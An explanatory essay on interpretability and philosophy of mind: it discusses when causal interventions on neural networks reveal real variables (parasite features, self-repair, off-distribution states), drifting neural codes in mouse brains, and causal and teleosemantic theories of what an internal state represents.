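The reason is simple for perpendicular directions. The swap must turn the difference between two inputs of different kinds, which is at least twice the separation, into a move of at least the maximum plus the threshold. It must also keep the move smaller than the gap when the two inputs are of the same kind and so differ by at most the spread. When the inequality holds, one amount of amplification can meet both requirements. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

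#### Making gender control the verb

They tested the idea on Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. They used short prompts such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", always with a singular subject. The researchers searched for a variable that would make the verb singular for men and plural for women, using 400 pairs of prompts to train the map and 50 others to test it. They compared ordinary rotations with a slightly more flexible map that rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates. In both cases they swapped a single coordinate.

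The more flexible map had a strong effect across Pythia's layers, greatest in layer 4, and rotations had a weaker effect. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best flexible map made the intended verb form about 17 times as likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did slightly better, at about 13 times compared with 12 for the flexible map. So we can't rely on rotations to prevent this kind of match.

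We can easily expose the parasite in this example by running the unmodified model on "The woman next to the counter". The model assigns a higher probability to a singular verb than to a plural one, contrary to the proposed algorithm's prediction. This test can't reveal a parasite when the model already gives the answers that the algorithm predicts.

#### Carrying the one

To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write 1, and carry 1 to the tens. One suggestion, from an interpretability benchmark, is that a language model might store whether to carry as a separate variable. If so, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should make the model answer 81 instead of 91.

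Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but nobody had found the carry in it using rotations. Sutter and colleagues trained the more flexible map on 34,400 pairs of sums, tested it on 1,000 other pairs, and found a variable that worked. They then ran several checks, mostly in layer 20, where it worked best.

They plotted the plane formed by the two transformed coordinates and moved sums to points across it. Sums with and without a carry separated cleanly along one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other. All the ordinary sums lay in a region where the answer did not change. The plot for gender and verbs looked the same. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on real agreement, where a plural subject takes a plural verb. In that case, the singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

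Deleting the whole plane lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. The model hardly needs this plane to add. But the drop is slightly bigger than for random planes, and other parts might have compensated for the loss, so this check isn't conclusive by itself.

The most persuasive check was a search for variables that make no sense, such as one in which carrying the one adds 7 to the answer. The researchers looked for variables that used the carry to shift the answer by each number from 1 to 9, and found all of them, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. In another test, they made Llama's judgement of whether a sentence was positive or negative depend on whether it was about food or entertainment. On words they hadn't used in training, the swap made the intended judgement 37 times as likely relative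 to the other one.

Because the absurd variants also succeeded, success with this map is weak evidence for any variable. Llama might still have a variable for carrying, stored in a curved code that linear maps can't find. The definition of a parasite is also incomplete, because Sutter and colleagues leave the requirement that the two directions be "causally independent" partly informal. Gender and verb number are clearly separate in English, but the carry is relevant to the tens digit, so the argument there relies on the shape of the plot and the success of the absurd variants. Other experiments could use the same control. We can train the same kind of map, on the same amount of data, to find something that the network plainly doesn't compute, and trust the original result only if this search does much worse.

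### Spare copies and apparent repair

A rewrite can also fail when the part does carry the information. Suppose we add a wire, B2′, to the matching circuit. It follows the same rule as B2, and C now compares B1 with "B2 or B2′". On (1,1,1,1) both wires are at 1, and C is 1. If we set only B2 to 0, B2′ is still at 1 and the answer doesn't change. The same happens if we set only B2′ to 0. These two deletions suggest that neither wire matters, although the circuit gets information about whether the faces match only through these wires.

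The result depends on which edit we choose. On (1,1,1,0), where the faces differ and both wires are 0, forcing B2 alone to 1 does change the answer. So we should test changes from 0 to 1 as well as from 1 to 0. We can also set both wires to 0 together, which makes C equal 0 on (1,1,1,1).

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that philosophers of causation have long had trouble with cases like this, which they call *overdetermination*, and that redundancy is very common in neural networks. He also discusses *preemption*, where a backup takes effect only if the usual cause is missing. Deleting one part at a time therefore wouldn't reveal the backup. Testing parts in pairs helps, but 100 parts make 4,950 pairs, and there may be more than one backup. Swapping a whole layer, which covers every copy in it, and then narrowing the search takes fewer tests.

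Language models seem to have backups of this kind. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers disabled one attention layer while a model was recalling facts and found that another attention layer's effect increased. This was surprising because layers aren't deleted in normal use, so it isn't obvious why training would produce backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this *self-repair* by comparing a part's direct contribution to the right answer's score with the drop in that score when the part is deleted. If a part contributes 0.5 but deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

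Ahmad and colleagues think that much of this apparent repair comes from neurons that counteract a signal even when nothing is wrong, and stop when we delete the signal. They call these neurons *counterweights*. Suppose one part contributes 5λ to the right answer, where λ is the dose of the signal, and a later neuron contributes 1 − 2λ. In a normal run λ is 1, so they contribute 5 and −1, a total of 4. If we remove the signal by setting λ to 0, they contribute 0 and 1, a total of 1. The total falls by only 3 even though the part contributed 5, and the difference of 2 looks like repair.

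A single deletion can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, because either could produce the same result. The control is to remove the signal gradually. A backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then start to respond, whereas the contribution of a counterweight should change along a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where γ is negative for a counterweight and positive for a neuron that passes the signal on.

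Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons and measured how the contributions of 81 later parts changed. The line relating contribution to signal strength had a clear slope for 68 parts, of which 52 counteracted the signal and 16 passed it on. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths well, with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. The slopes tended to be steeper where a model's fixed weights connected the neuron and the later part more strongly, which supports the idea that the opposition existed before the intervention.

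These proportions may not hold for other parts of the models, because the tested parts were chosen for outputs that favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "false". The lines also fit only between a normal signal and a complete swap, and the response levels off beyond that. Still, when a deletion has little effect, we have to consider counterweights as well as spare copies. Unlike a spare copy, which carries the same information as the deleted part, a counterweight need only respond to that part.

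### States that no input produces

Edits can also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. In the hand-built network for the matching task, no input can set both h3 and h4 to 1, and the network answered wrongly when we did. The researchers who turned the dials in Llama had to amplify the signal to ten times its normal strength. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such experiments normally produce unnatural states, and ask when this matters.

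Ordinary swaps of single coordinates can also put a network into an unusual state. Suppose that all of its normal activations for one kind of input lie within a circle of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1,0) in one run and the second from (0,1) in another, we get (1,1), which is outside the circle because it is √2, or about 1.41, from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that if we try enough combinations, some must fall outside the normal region unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also found unusual states in practice with three popular methods, including distributed alignment search.

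Grant and colleagues call a departure from normal states harmless if later parts of the network ignore it. In the copying network of Makelov and colleagues, every normal state has the form (x,0,x), but the false swap produced (3,2,1). The change in h1 from 1 to 3 is harmless, at least for claims about the output, because nothing reads h1. The 2 on h2 is what Grant and colleagues call *pernicious*, because no input produces it and it opens a path to the output that the network doesn't otherwise use. An edit that gives the predicted answer in the test can also have unnoticed side effects that would change behaviour in some other setting. Whether a departure is harmful therefore depends on what we want to claim.

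We can check for this problem by comparing the edited states with states from ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues use the *earth mover's distance*, which treats each set of states as a pile of earth and measures the work needed to reshape one pile into the other. Two samples of ordinary states also differ a little, so we need the distance between them as a baseline.

They also tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty to the search that favours edits keeping the network close to states it reaches by itself. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty kept the network closer to those states without making the swaps less successful. In small artificial tasks, a version of the penalty also made the swaps work better on new kinds of input. They present the penalty as a first step rather than a complete solution.

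A parasite feature could still pass this check. Sutter and colleagues point out that the steering direction may be active in normal runs, so the edited state might be close to one the network reaches on different inputs. In the gender and number example, the swap left gender at 0, which no sentence produces. If the model also processed sentences about children, whose gender is unknown, (0,2) might look fairly ordinary. We would then need to separate gender from number to see that the swap had joined them.

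## Is the bearer the same part in every state?

When we swap B2 between two runs of the matching circuit, we read a wire in one run and write its value to the same wire in the other. This works because B2 is always on that wire. Many systems move their values around, and then the same edit can miss the intended value or change something else.

An ordinary computer routinely changes which part holds a value. Suppose a program for the matching task compares the faces first and then the shapes. The processor has only a few *registers* for the values it is working on. When it needs a register for something else, it stores the old value in the *cache*, a small, fast memory nearby, and the cache later writes it to the larger, slower main memory. On input (1,1,1,0), B2 is 0, but if the faces matched on the previous input, the cache and main memory still hold a 1 from that run.

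| Moment | Register | Cache | Main memory | Where the program would read B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after comparing the faces | 0 | 1 | 1 | register |
| After storing B2 and comparing the shapes | 1 (now B1) | 0 | 1 | cache |
| After the cache passes B2 on and takes in other data | 1 (still B1) | other data | 0 | main memory |

At the second moment, main memory holds a stale copy. Rewriting it has no effect on the answer, because the program reads the cache, which will soon overwrite main memory. Forcing the cache to 1 changes the answer from no to yes. Forcing the register to 0 also changes the answer to yes, but only because the register now holds B1. If we looked only at the answer, we might think the register still carried B2.

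So we can mean three things when we ask whether the bearer stays the same:

- **Place:** does the same physical part carry the value each time?
- **Code:** does the same condition of that part stand for the same value?
- **Role:** do the same things set the value, and does it affect the same things?

B2 keeps its role at all three moments but changes place. Its code, described in bits, stays the same unless the computer encrypts what it sends to main memory, as some do. The code could also change while the place stayed fixed, for example if engineers rebuilt the circuit so that 0 on B2's wire meant "match" and adjusted the gate that computes C to suit.

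### Neurons that drift

The cells in the hippocampus that respond to a familiar place can change over time, although neuroscientists long assumed that they stayed the same. Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain* traces doubts about that assumption to a 2013 study in *Nature Neuroscience*. Some cells became active each time mice returned to a maze, but the active group as a whole changed over several weeks. Neuroscientists use the term *representational drift* for a gradual change in which neurons respond to something while the animal's behaviour and surroundings stay much the same.

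In one of the clearest cases, *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) recorded from the piriform cortex of mice, which many neuroscientists thought identified the odour an animal was smelling. Using thin probes cemented in place, they followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Every eight days the mice smelled a set of four or eight neutral odours, seven times each. Only 2.8% of the neurons kept stable responses to the whole set. A linear classifier trained to identify the odours from the first day's activity performed close to chance on the last day's. With only the first 200 milliseconds of activity after a sniff, its accuracy fell from 74% to 33%, where chance was 25%.

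The shape of a neuron's electrical signal on day 32 had a median correlation of 0.97 with its shape on day 0, compared with 0.31 between different neurons on the same day, which suggests that the probes hadn't lost the original neurons and picked up their neighbours. Schoonover and colleagues also treated the population's response to an odour as a list of numbers and measured the angle between the lists from different days, where 90 degrees means no resemblance. Responses to odours that the mice smelled daily turned by about 0.4 degrees a day, and responses to unfamiliar odours by 0.9. Since both figures came from the same neurons in the same sessions, losing track of the neurons can't easily explain the difference.

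The researchers also paired one odour with a shock. The mice kept fleeing from it, even though the activity it produced drifted about as fast as the activity for neutral odours. Either something downstream in the brain adjusts to the changes, or the mice recognise the odour by another route. Schoonover and colleagues take the second possibility seriously. The olfactory bulb, an earlier stage, sends odour information to several regions besides the piriform cortex, and *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses in the bulb over months. Nobody rewrote the drifting activity in this experiment, so we can't tell whether it was more like B2 or the lamp soldered to B2.

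### Is it drift, or has something else changed?

Some researchers suspect that the neurons are responding to differences nobody measured. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* explains drift by changes in how excitable neurons are, but it also mentions the suggestion that drift reflects day-to-day changes in the animals' behavior, citing Sadeh and Clopath's (2022) analysis of recordings from the mouse visual system.

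*Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) reports that, in mice placed in a virtual reality that controlled what they sensed, differences in the environment or in behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. According to IFLScience's *Memories of places drift in the brain even when the environment doesn't change*, the team identified 391 *place cells*, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, in six mice. Only 164 of them (41.9%) fired at the same spot on the fifth day as on the first. The more excitable cells drifted less.

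Drift may also have several components. In *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift* (2023), mice visited two familiar environments at different intervals. The passage of time changed how active the neurons were, while experience changed where in the environment they fired.

In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, where Ramirez and colleagues had marked cells to create a false memory. This markedly reduced drift in CA1, a later part of the hippocampus. They also found that changes were concentrated around the transitions between episodes rather than building up steadily during an experience. They conclude that drift helps to turn repeated experiences into separate memories. *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term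 memory*, an earlier paper whose title suggests a similar idea, followed over 1,000 cells per mouse on two familiar tracks for two weeks.

If this is right, some apparent changes of bearer are changes in what is represented. Tuesday's activity may differ from Monday's because it represents Tuesday's visit. If we tested only for the mouse's location, we would treat the two visits as the same state and conclude that the bearer of the location had moved. We would need to vary place and occasion separately, just as we needed inputs that separated B2 from A4 and C.

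### Does a stable code survive underneath?

Whether drift changes the bearer or the code depends partly on how large a part of the system we count as the bearer. If the bearer of an odour representation is the set of neurons that respond to the odour, the bearer changes, but if it is the activity of the whole population, the bearer stays the same and the code changes. Supporters of a stable code usually take the second view and look for a feature of the population's activity that stays the same while individual neurons' responses change.

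*The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* reports that, by several measures, an animal's maps of one environment at different times differ as much as its maps of two different environments. A minority of cells can still keep their tuning for months.

*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (Peters, Hope and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of the question. Six mice walked round a figure-8 maze while a robotic arm supported a microscope over their heads. The researchers recorded more than 110,000 neurons in four regions of the cortex, in up to 14 sessions over 47 days. They divided the maze into 36 positions and compared the population's activity at each position across sessions. The correlation averaged 0.466 between neighbouring sessions and 0.117 between the first and last. When they removed the changes that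 position, speed, acceleration and force could account for, the activity drifted only slightly more slowly.

Peters and colleagues then made a 36-by-36 table for each session, showing how similar the activity at each position was to that at every other. These tables hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.957 between sessions. So the neurons for two neighbouring positions might be different a month later, but their patterns of activity would still be about as similar to each other. They also looked for the rotation (or reflection) that best aligned one session's activity with another's. It raised the average correlation from 0.334 to 0.979. With the positions shuffled, the best alignment reached only 0.497.

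These two results are less independent than they may seem. A rotation can line up two sets of points whenever the distances within each set are the same, so if the tables match, a good rotation nearly always exists. Part of the match may also come from the maze itself. Any neurons that respond to stretches of a track will give similar activity at neighbouring positions, and shuffling the positions removes this similarity. Peters and colleagues found a similar overall shape in all six mice, which have no neurons in common, so the shape is evidence about what the cortex represents but doesn't identify a particular part of one brain.

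Schoonover and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for odours and got the opposite result. The relations between odours drifted too, and approached what they found after shuffling the odour labels. The experiments may not conflict, since places along a track have natural neighbours and Schoonover and colleagues chose odours that were as different as possible. But a stable geometry doesn't seem to be a general feature of drifting populations.

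A unit that uses a representation can stop working even if the representation's geometry is perfectly preserved. Suppose two units are at (1,0) for "match" and (0,1) for "differ", and a later unit computes the first value minus the second. It gets 1 for "match" and −1 for "differ". If the code is rotated by 90 degrees, "match" becomes (0,1) and "differ" becomes (−1,0). The two points are as far apart as before, but the later unit now gets −1 for both. To get its original outputs, it has to add the two values instead. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* points out that tables of similarity stay the same under any rotation, so neurons can swap roles without affecting behaviour. But behaviour is unaffected only if the later stages adjust to the rotation.

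Such adjustment is possible. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, show that a later stage can track a drifting code more easily when a few neurons change abruptly than when all of them change slightly. The later stage can then rely on the neurons whose signals still agree and relearn the rest. In recordings from two regions of the cortex, they found that drift didn't follow the pattern of many small random steps. This doesn't establish that the brain uses this method.

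### Values that move within a network

Once training ends, a neural network's weights usually stay fixed, so the way it encodes information doesn't drift from day to day. But a value can still appear at a different position in each text the network reads. In a story about John and Mary, "John" may come first or second, and a language model has to keep track of who did what in either order. Keeping each attribute attached to the right individual is called *binding*.

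In the names task, GPT-2's middle layers pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later components favour the other name. This value works like an address in a computer. If we copy "second" from one text into another, the model should favour whoever is named first in the new text. So we might find no fixed part that carries "John is the giver", because the names and the order are in different places and we need both to work out who gave the milk.

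The recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues (2024) go further, because they mark a symbol's position in a list by size alone. We can imitate their code with two units, one for the symbol *a* and one for *b*. The first symbol in the list adds 1 to its unit, the second adds 0.1 and the third adds 0.01. The list *a, b, a* gives (1.01, 0.1). To read it, a network could repeat two steps:

1. Find the larger value. Here it is the first, so the first symbol is *a*.
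2. Subtract that symbol's contribution, which leaves (0.01, 0.1). The larger value is now the second, so the next symbol is *b*.

Subtracting 0.1 then leaves (0.01, 0), so the last symbol is *a*. The unit for *a* carries both the first and third symbols, and we can tell them apart only by size. No straight line through this space gives a reading that depends on the third symbol alone. Yet the third symbol has a definite role, because changing the state to (1, 0.11) changes only that symbol, making the list *a, b, b*.

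### Changes that keep the parts separate

If a code changes, or two networks use different codes, when can we still say that the same part carries the same thing? Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, answer a precise version of this question. They start with a system whose coordinates fall into *blocks*, each of which carries one concept. In the hand-built network, for example, the block for B2 might be the units h3 and h4. They then ask which reversible changes of coordinates preserve every possible assignment of concepts to blocks. After such a change, each concept must still have its own separate group of coordinates, and setting a concept must still mean setting that group to fixed values.

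The answer is that the change must have the form

T = σ ∘ D,

where D changes the coordinates inside each block without mixing blocks, and σ then moves coordinates to new positions. The blocks' labels move with them. Any change of this form preserves every assignment, and any other change breaks at least one.

Their example of a change that fails has two variables, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. Each is its own block and carries its own concept. The new variables are y1 = x1 XOR x2 and y2 = x2, where XOR gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 otherwise.

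| x1, x2 | y1, y2 | After setting x1 to 0 | The same state in new variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the last column, y1 always equals y2, so an operation that set x1 to a constant has become one that copies y2 into y1. The concepts also no longer have separate places, because x1 depends on both new variables and y2 is the only bearer of x2. This is essentially what happened in the second matching circuit, where B2 depended on whether D1 and D2 agreed. Geiger and colleagues allow that translation, but by the theorem, it leaves B1 and B2 without parts of their own.

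The proof that no larger class works uses the most demanding assignment, in which each concept is the complete value of its block. A change of coordinates preserves this assignment only if we can recover each original block from one new group of coordinates. Since the whole change is reversible, each recovery must be reversible too, so the change has the form σ ∘ D.

A less demanding assignment can still hold after a change that mixes blocks. For example, four variables could form two blocks, (x1, x2) and (x3, x4), where each concept is whether the two values in its block differ. If we replace x1 with x1 XOR x3 and x2 with x2 XOR x3, the values in the first block either both flip or both stay the same, so whether they differ doesn't change. The state (1,0,1,0) becomes (0,1,1,0), and both concepts are still 1. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every mixture of blocks destroys the concept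 we care about.

If neural drift rotates the code within one group of neurons, that group can go on carrying a location even though its internal code changes. If the rotation mixes the group with its neighbours, the group may not keep carrying that location. Peters and colleagues fitted their alignment to the whole recorded population, so its success doesn't show whether smaller groups continued to carry the same information.

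#### Moving an edit from one network to another

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the theorem with *autoencoders*, networks trained to compress an input into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The inputs were lists of ten numbers generated from four hidden factors, s1, u1, s2 and u2. Each autoencoder had two blocks of two numbers and could represent (s1, u1) in either block, using any code. The concepts were s1 and s2.

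The researchers trained one reference network and ten others, then moved edits between them:

1. Using examples with known values, they found which block of the reference network carried s1 and how to read it.
2. They chose a new value for s1 and changed the block by the smallest amount that produced it. Many block values give the same s1, because the block also carries u1, so they needed a rule for choosing one.
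3. They fitted a map from this block to the matching block in another network, by giving both networks the same inputs.
4. They used the map to make the same edit in the second network, and compared its output with an input in which only s1 had changed.

On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always giving the average, the error was about 0.007 in the reference network and between 0.009 and 0.012 in the others. The others' error was only slightly worse than the networks' ordinary error in rebuilding inputs, which was just under 0.008. So the edit kept its role even though the second network had learned its own code.

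The experiment was easy in several ways. The networks' design matched the way the inputs were made, and only four of the ten extra networks rebuilt inputs well enough to be included. The researchers also used the true values of s1 and s2 to find the blocks. They present the result as an illustration, not as a method for discovering blocks in a network such as a language model.

### The same algorithm in two networks

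Zaghw and colleagues knew which concepts they were looking for. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can't list every such network, so they create a sample of them by altering components that don't matter for the task.

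In each round, the method makes a variant of both networks. It then checks whether each network's activations are closer to its own variant's than to the other network's, allowing for linear changes of code. If s is the number of times that the variant is closer in n rounds, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

Each round has two comparisons. If the variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0, so the two networks are easy to tell apart. If the variant is closer half the time, s is n and the score is 1.

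Sun and Toneva first used a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, built a network for each, and made 100 variants of each network with different designs and weights. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its members. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group but 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

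They then tried the names task on GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found that models in each family solve the task in a similar way, but that the two families differ. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs across the families scored higher than expected, and the researchers couldn't establish why. Models in the same family also share training data and much of their design, so the high scores within families could partly reflect those similarities instead of a common algorithm. The task with ten numbers is better evidence on this point because the variants of one algorithm in that task had different designs.

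If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one. But they couldn't tell from a high score which part of the large model corresponds to B2 in the small one. Since the comparison is linear, it might also miss a match between a network with a code like Csordás's and one that gives each position in the list its own direction.

### Pointing to a part that moves

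We can still point to B2 in an ordinary computer at any moment if we know its addressing scheme. Suppose the computer has two memory cells, M0 and M1, and an address, a. When a is 0, B2 is in M0 and B1 is in M1. When a is 1, they are swapped. Setting M0 to 1 therefore sets B2 to 1 when a is 0, and B1 to 1 when a is 1. As in the XOR example, what the edit does depends on the current state, so the change from cells to variables isn't of the form σ ∘ D. The theorem's guarantee covers parts that are rearranged once and for all, but not parts that change places while the machine runs.

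We have to read the address before we can set B2, much as we had to look up B1 first on the wheel with 16 positions. But here the machine itself uses the address, and the wheel has nothing that plays this role. If we change a from 0 to 1 and leave the cells alone, the program will read M1 as B2, so we can test the address by intervention, as we tested the wire. Chalmers suggested describing such machines as a larger automaton with fixed regions. Here the regions would be the two cells and the address, and B2 would be the content of the cell that the address picks out.

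A role without a rule for finding its bearer is much less informative. For example, one wire could always be at 0 and another always at 1. We could say that B2 is on whichever wire has the correct verdict, and we would be right on every input. This is Putnam's trick again, except that we are choosing places instead of labels. To avoid it, we have to be able to find the bearer without already knowing the value it should have.

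For drifting neurons we don't yet have such a rule. Schoonover and colleagues found that responses from day 0 to day 24 didn't reveal which neurons would be most informative about odours on day 32, so they had to present the odours again to find out. Until someone finds what the rest of the brain uses to follow the changes, a claim that certain neurons carry an odour needs a date. If the brain has an adaptive reader like the one Micou and O'Leary describe, it could supply the rule, because the strength of its connections at a given time would show which neurons it was relying on.

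## What connects the bearer to things outside the system?

Suppose someone is running a matching circuit and we have found B2 in it. B2 is on one wire in every state, and each edit to it changes C as the algorithm predicts, but we still don't know what B2 is about.

Suppose a camera reads two cards and sets A3 and A4. The cards show faces in the first hour and arrows in the second, with 1 for an upward arrow and 0 for a downward one. On each of the 16 inputs we can leave B2 alone, force it to 0 or force it to 1, and all 48 experiments have the same results in both hours. But forcing B2 to 1 on (1,1,1,0) makes the circuit wrong about faces in the first hour and about arrows in the second. Editing the other variables or replacing their rules wouldn't distinguish the hours either, because the rules are the same in both.

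Even if we tell the experimenter that the cards show faces, the circuit doesn't determine whether 1 stands for a smile or a frown. If we swap 0 and 1 on both A3 and A4, B2 keeps its value on every input, so the circuit works equally well either way.

Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that inputs and outputs already have content. In their example, a child processes the stimuli and forms an internal record of the diamond and the faces, but they set aside how that record came to be about diamonds and faces. They mention, without committing to it, a stronger view called *conceptual role semantics*, on which a state's content may consist entirely of its role within the system. If that view counts only what happens inside the circuit, it implies that B2 has the same content in both hours.

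Putnam made a similar point about words in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. In 1750, before anyone could tell the two liquids apart, a person on Earth and an exact double on Twin Earth would have had the same things going on inside them. But when they said "water", they were talking about different liquids. (The human body contains water, so the double couldn't really be exact. The circuit is a cleaner case, because it contains neither faces nor arrows.)

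### Which cause is the referent?

We can also experiment outside the circuit. Replacing a smiling card with a frowning one changes B2, while painting the back of the card doesn't. According to *causal theories* of content, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. According to *informational theories*, which are similar, it represents whatever it carries information about. These theories easily explain how one wire can represent faces and later represent arrows.

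But B2 has a whole chain of causes. The faces affect the light, the light affects the camera's sensor, and the sensor sets A3 and A4. Suppose the camera misreads each face 10% of the time, independently. The comparison of the faces then comes out right if the camera reads both correctly or misreads both, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. With all 16 inputs equally likely, B2 carries

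1 − H(0.82) ≈ 0.32 bits

about whether the faces match, where H(0.82) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 82% of the time. It still carries a full bit about whether A3 equals A4. This is an instance of a general theorem. In a chain where each link depends only on the one before, a state never carries more information about a distant link than about a nearer one. So if we choose as the referent whatever B2 carries most information about, we get the circuit's own inputs and not the faces.

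The choice of link also determines what counts as a mistake. If B2 is about the voltages on A3 and A4, it is right whenever the gates work, even when the camera makes an error. If B2 is about the faces, it is wrong 18% of the time. We can apply Harding's three conditions only after specifying which property we are asking about.

Simple causal theories have trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose the camera reads a smile in deep shadow as a frown. A lit smile next to a shadowed one then sets B2 to 0. If B2 represents whatever causes it, then 0 means "the faces differ, or one of them is in shadow", and B2 is correct. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Fred Dretske suggested that a state's content comes from what it indicated during a period of learning, so the state can be in error when something else causes it later. Critics replied that shadows might have been present during learning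 too, and that nothing marks when learning ends.

Jerry Fodor answers by comparing the causal links. Shadowed smiles set B2 to 0 only because frowns next to smiles do, so if the camera couldn't register frowns, shadowed smiles wouldn't set B2 to 0 either. If we removed the shadows with a lamp, however, the camera would still register frowns. The link with shadows therefore depends on the link with frowns and not the reverse, so only frowns belong in the content. But the link with frowns depends in turn on patterns of light, which suggests that B2 is about light. Fodor replies that no single pattern of light is common to all frowns. This is plausible for a person, who recognises frowns from many angles, but less plausible for a camera that is always shown the same printed card, because the frowns it registers may all share one pattern.

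### What the bearer is for

*Teleosemantics* explains mistakes in representation by appealing to what a state is supposed to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories make content depend at least partly on functions. Most supporters identify a thing's function with what it was selected for, by natural selection or a similar process, according to an older edition of the encyclopedia. Just as a heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping, a state can fail to correspond to the facts and still be about them.

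Ruth Millikan distinguishes the *producer* of a representation from its *consumer*, which acts on it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies this distinction to a monkey that gives a call and another that responds. The consumer's behaviour determines what the call means. If the second monkey runs up a tree, and this has helped monkeys to survive only when a leopard was near, the call means that there is a leopard. It would still mean this even if most calls were false alarms, because something can have a function that it rarely performs. An informational theory has more trouble with this case, since a call that is usually false is an unreliable sign of leopards.

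It is harder to say exactly what a function is. A frog flicks its tongue at small dark things that move past it. In a pond these are mostly flies, but in a laboratory it will also snap at pellets. Millikan would say that the frog's visual signal represents food, because the signal helped the frog's ancestors only when the tongue brought back something to eat. On this view, a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander argued that the signal represents what its producer was selected to respond to, which is something small, dark and moving, so the signal is correct about the pellet. She pointed out that physiologists explain the frog's vision in these terms, and that a frog can snap at pellets even when its eyes and brain are working normally.

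According to PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content*, the main objection to teleosemantics is that if functions are not determinate, neither are the contents that depend on them. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the similar case of a type of neuron whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. The paper warns that if we accept that there is no answer as to which it represents, we might have to say the same of many states in the human brain, although cognitive scientists' best theories seem to give those states determinate contents.

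Millikan and Neander seem to be explaining different things about the frog. We need to mention food to explain why frogs have kept this reflex, but the small dark thing is enough to explain where the tongue goes on a particular occasion. Shagrir's three-band gate also had two correct descriptions that suited different explanations. But the gate's user could choose a purpose for it, while a frog that fills its stomach with pellets will starve regardless of what we are trying to explain. That is a reason to keep food in the account of what went wrong, even if the signal is only about size, darkness and movement.

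According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of content should also explain how we can represent things that don't exist. Unicorns never existed, so our ancestors can't have benefited from responding to them. A teleosemantic theory would have to build "unicorn" out of other contents, such as "horse" and "horn", whose functions have a history.

### What explains success

Nicholas Shea's account relies more on the system's successes. A system has a *task function* if it reliably brings about some outcome in varied circumstances, and evolution, learning, the system's own survival or a designer has helped keep that outcome in place. A state's content is the condition that explains how the system brings about that outcome. The explanation can rely on a correlation or a shared structure.

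Suppose a shop uses our circuit to sort cards, and keeps it because it sorts them well. If two printed faces matched but glare made their patterns of light differ, the circuit would sort wrongly. Its success depends on B2 agreeing with the faces, and the light matters only because it helps bring about that agreement. So Shea's account gives us a reason to say that B2 represents the faces rather than another link in the chain of causes. B2 misrepresents when it disagrees with the faces, which explains why a card ends up in the wrong box.

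On this account, what B2 represents depends on the circuit's history. If lightning struck a swamp and happened to assemble a copy of the circuit, the copy would sort cards just as well, but its B2 would represent nothing at first. Many people find this odd. Shea can answer that the copy has no past successes to explain, and that it would gain content as its sorting began to keep it in use. History also matters in the case of the arrows. When the first arrow arrives, nothing in the circuit's history concerns arrows, so B2 is presumably still about faces and is being used on the wrong cards. If the shop keeps the circuit because it sorts arrows well, the content changes even though the wiring does not. On a causal theory that considers only present causes, the content changes with the first arrow.

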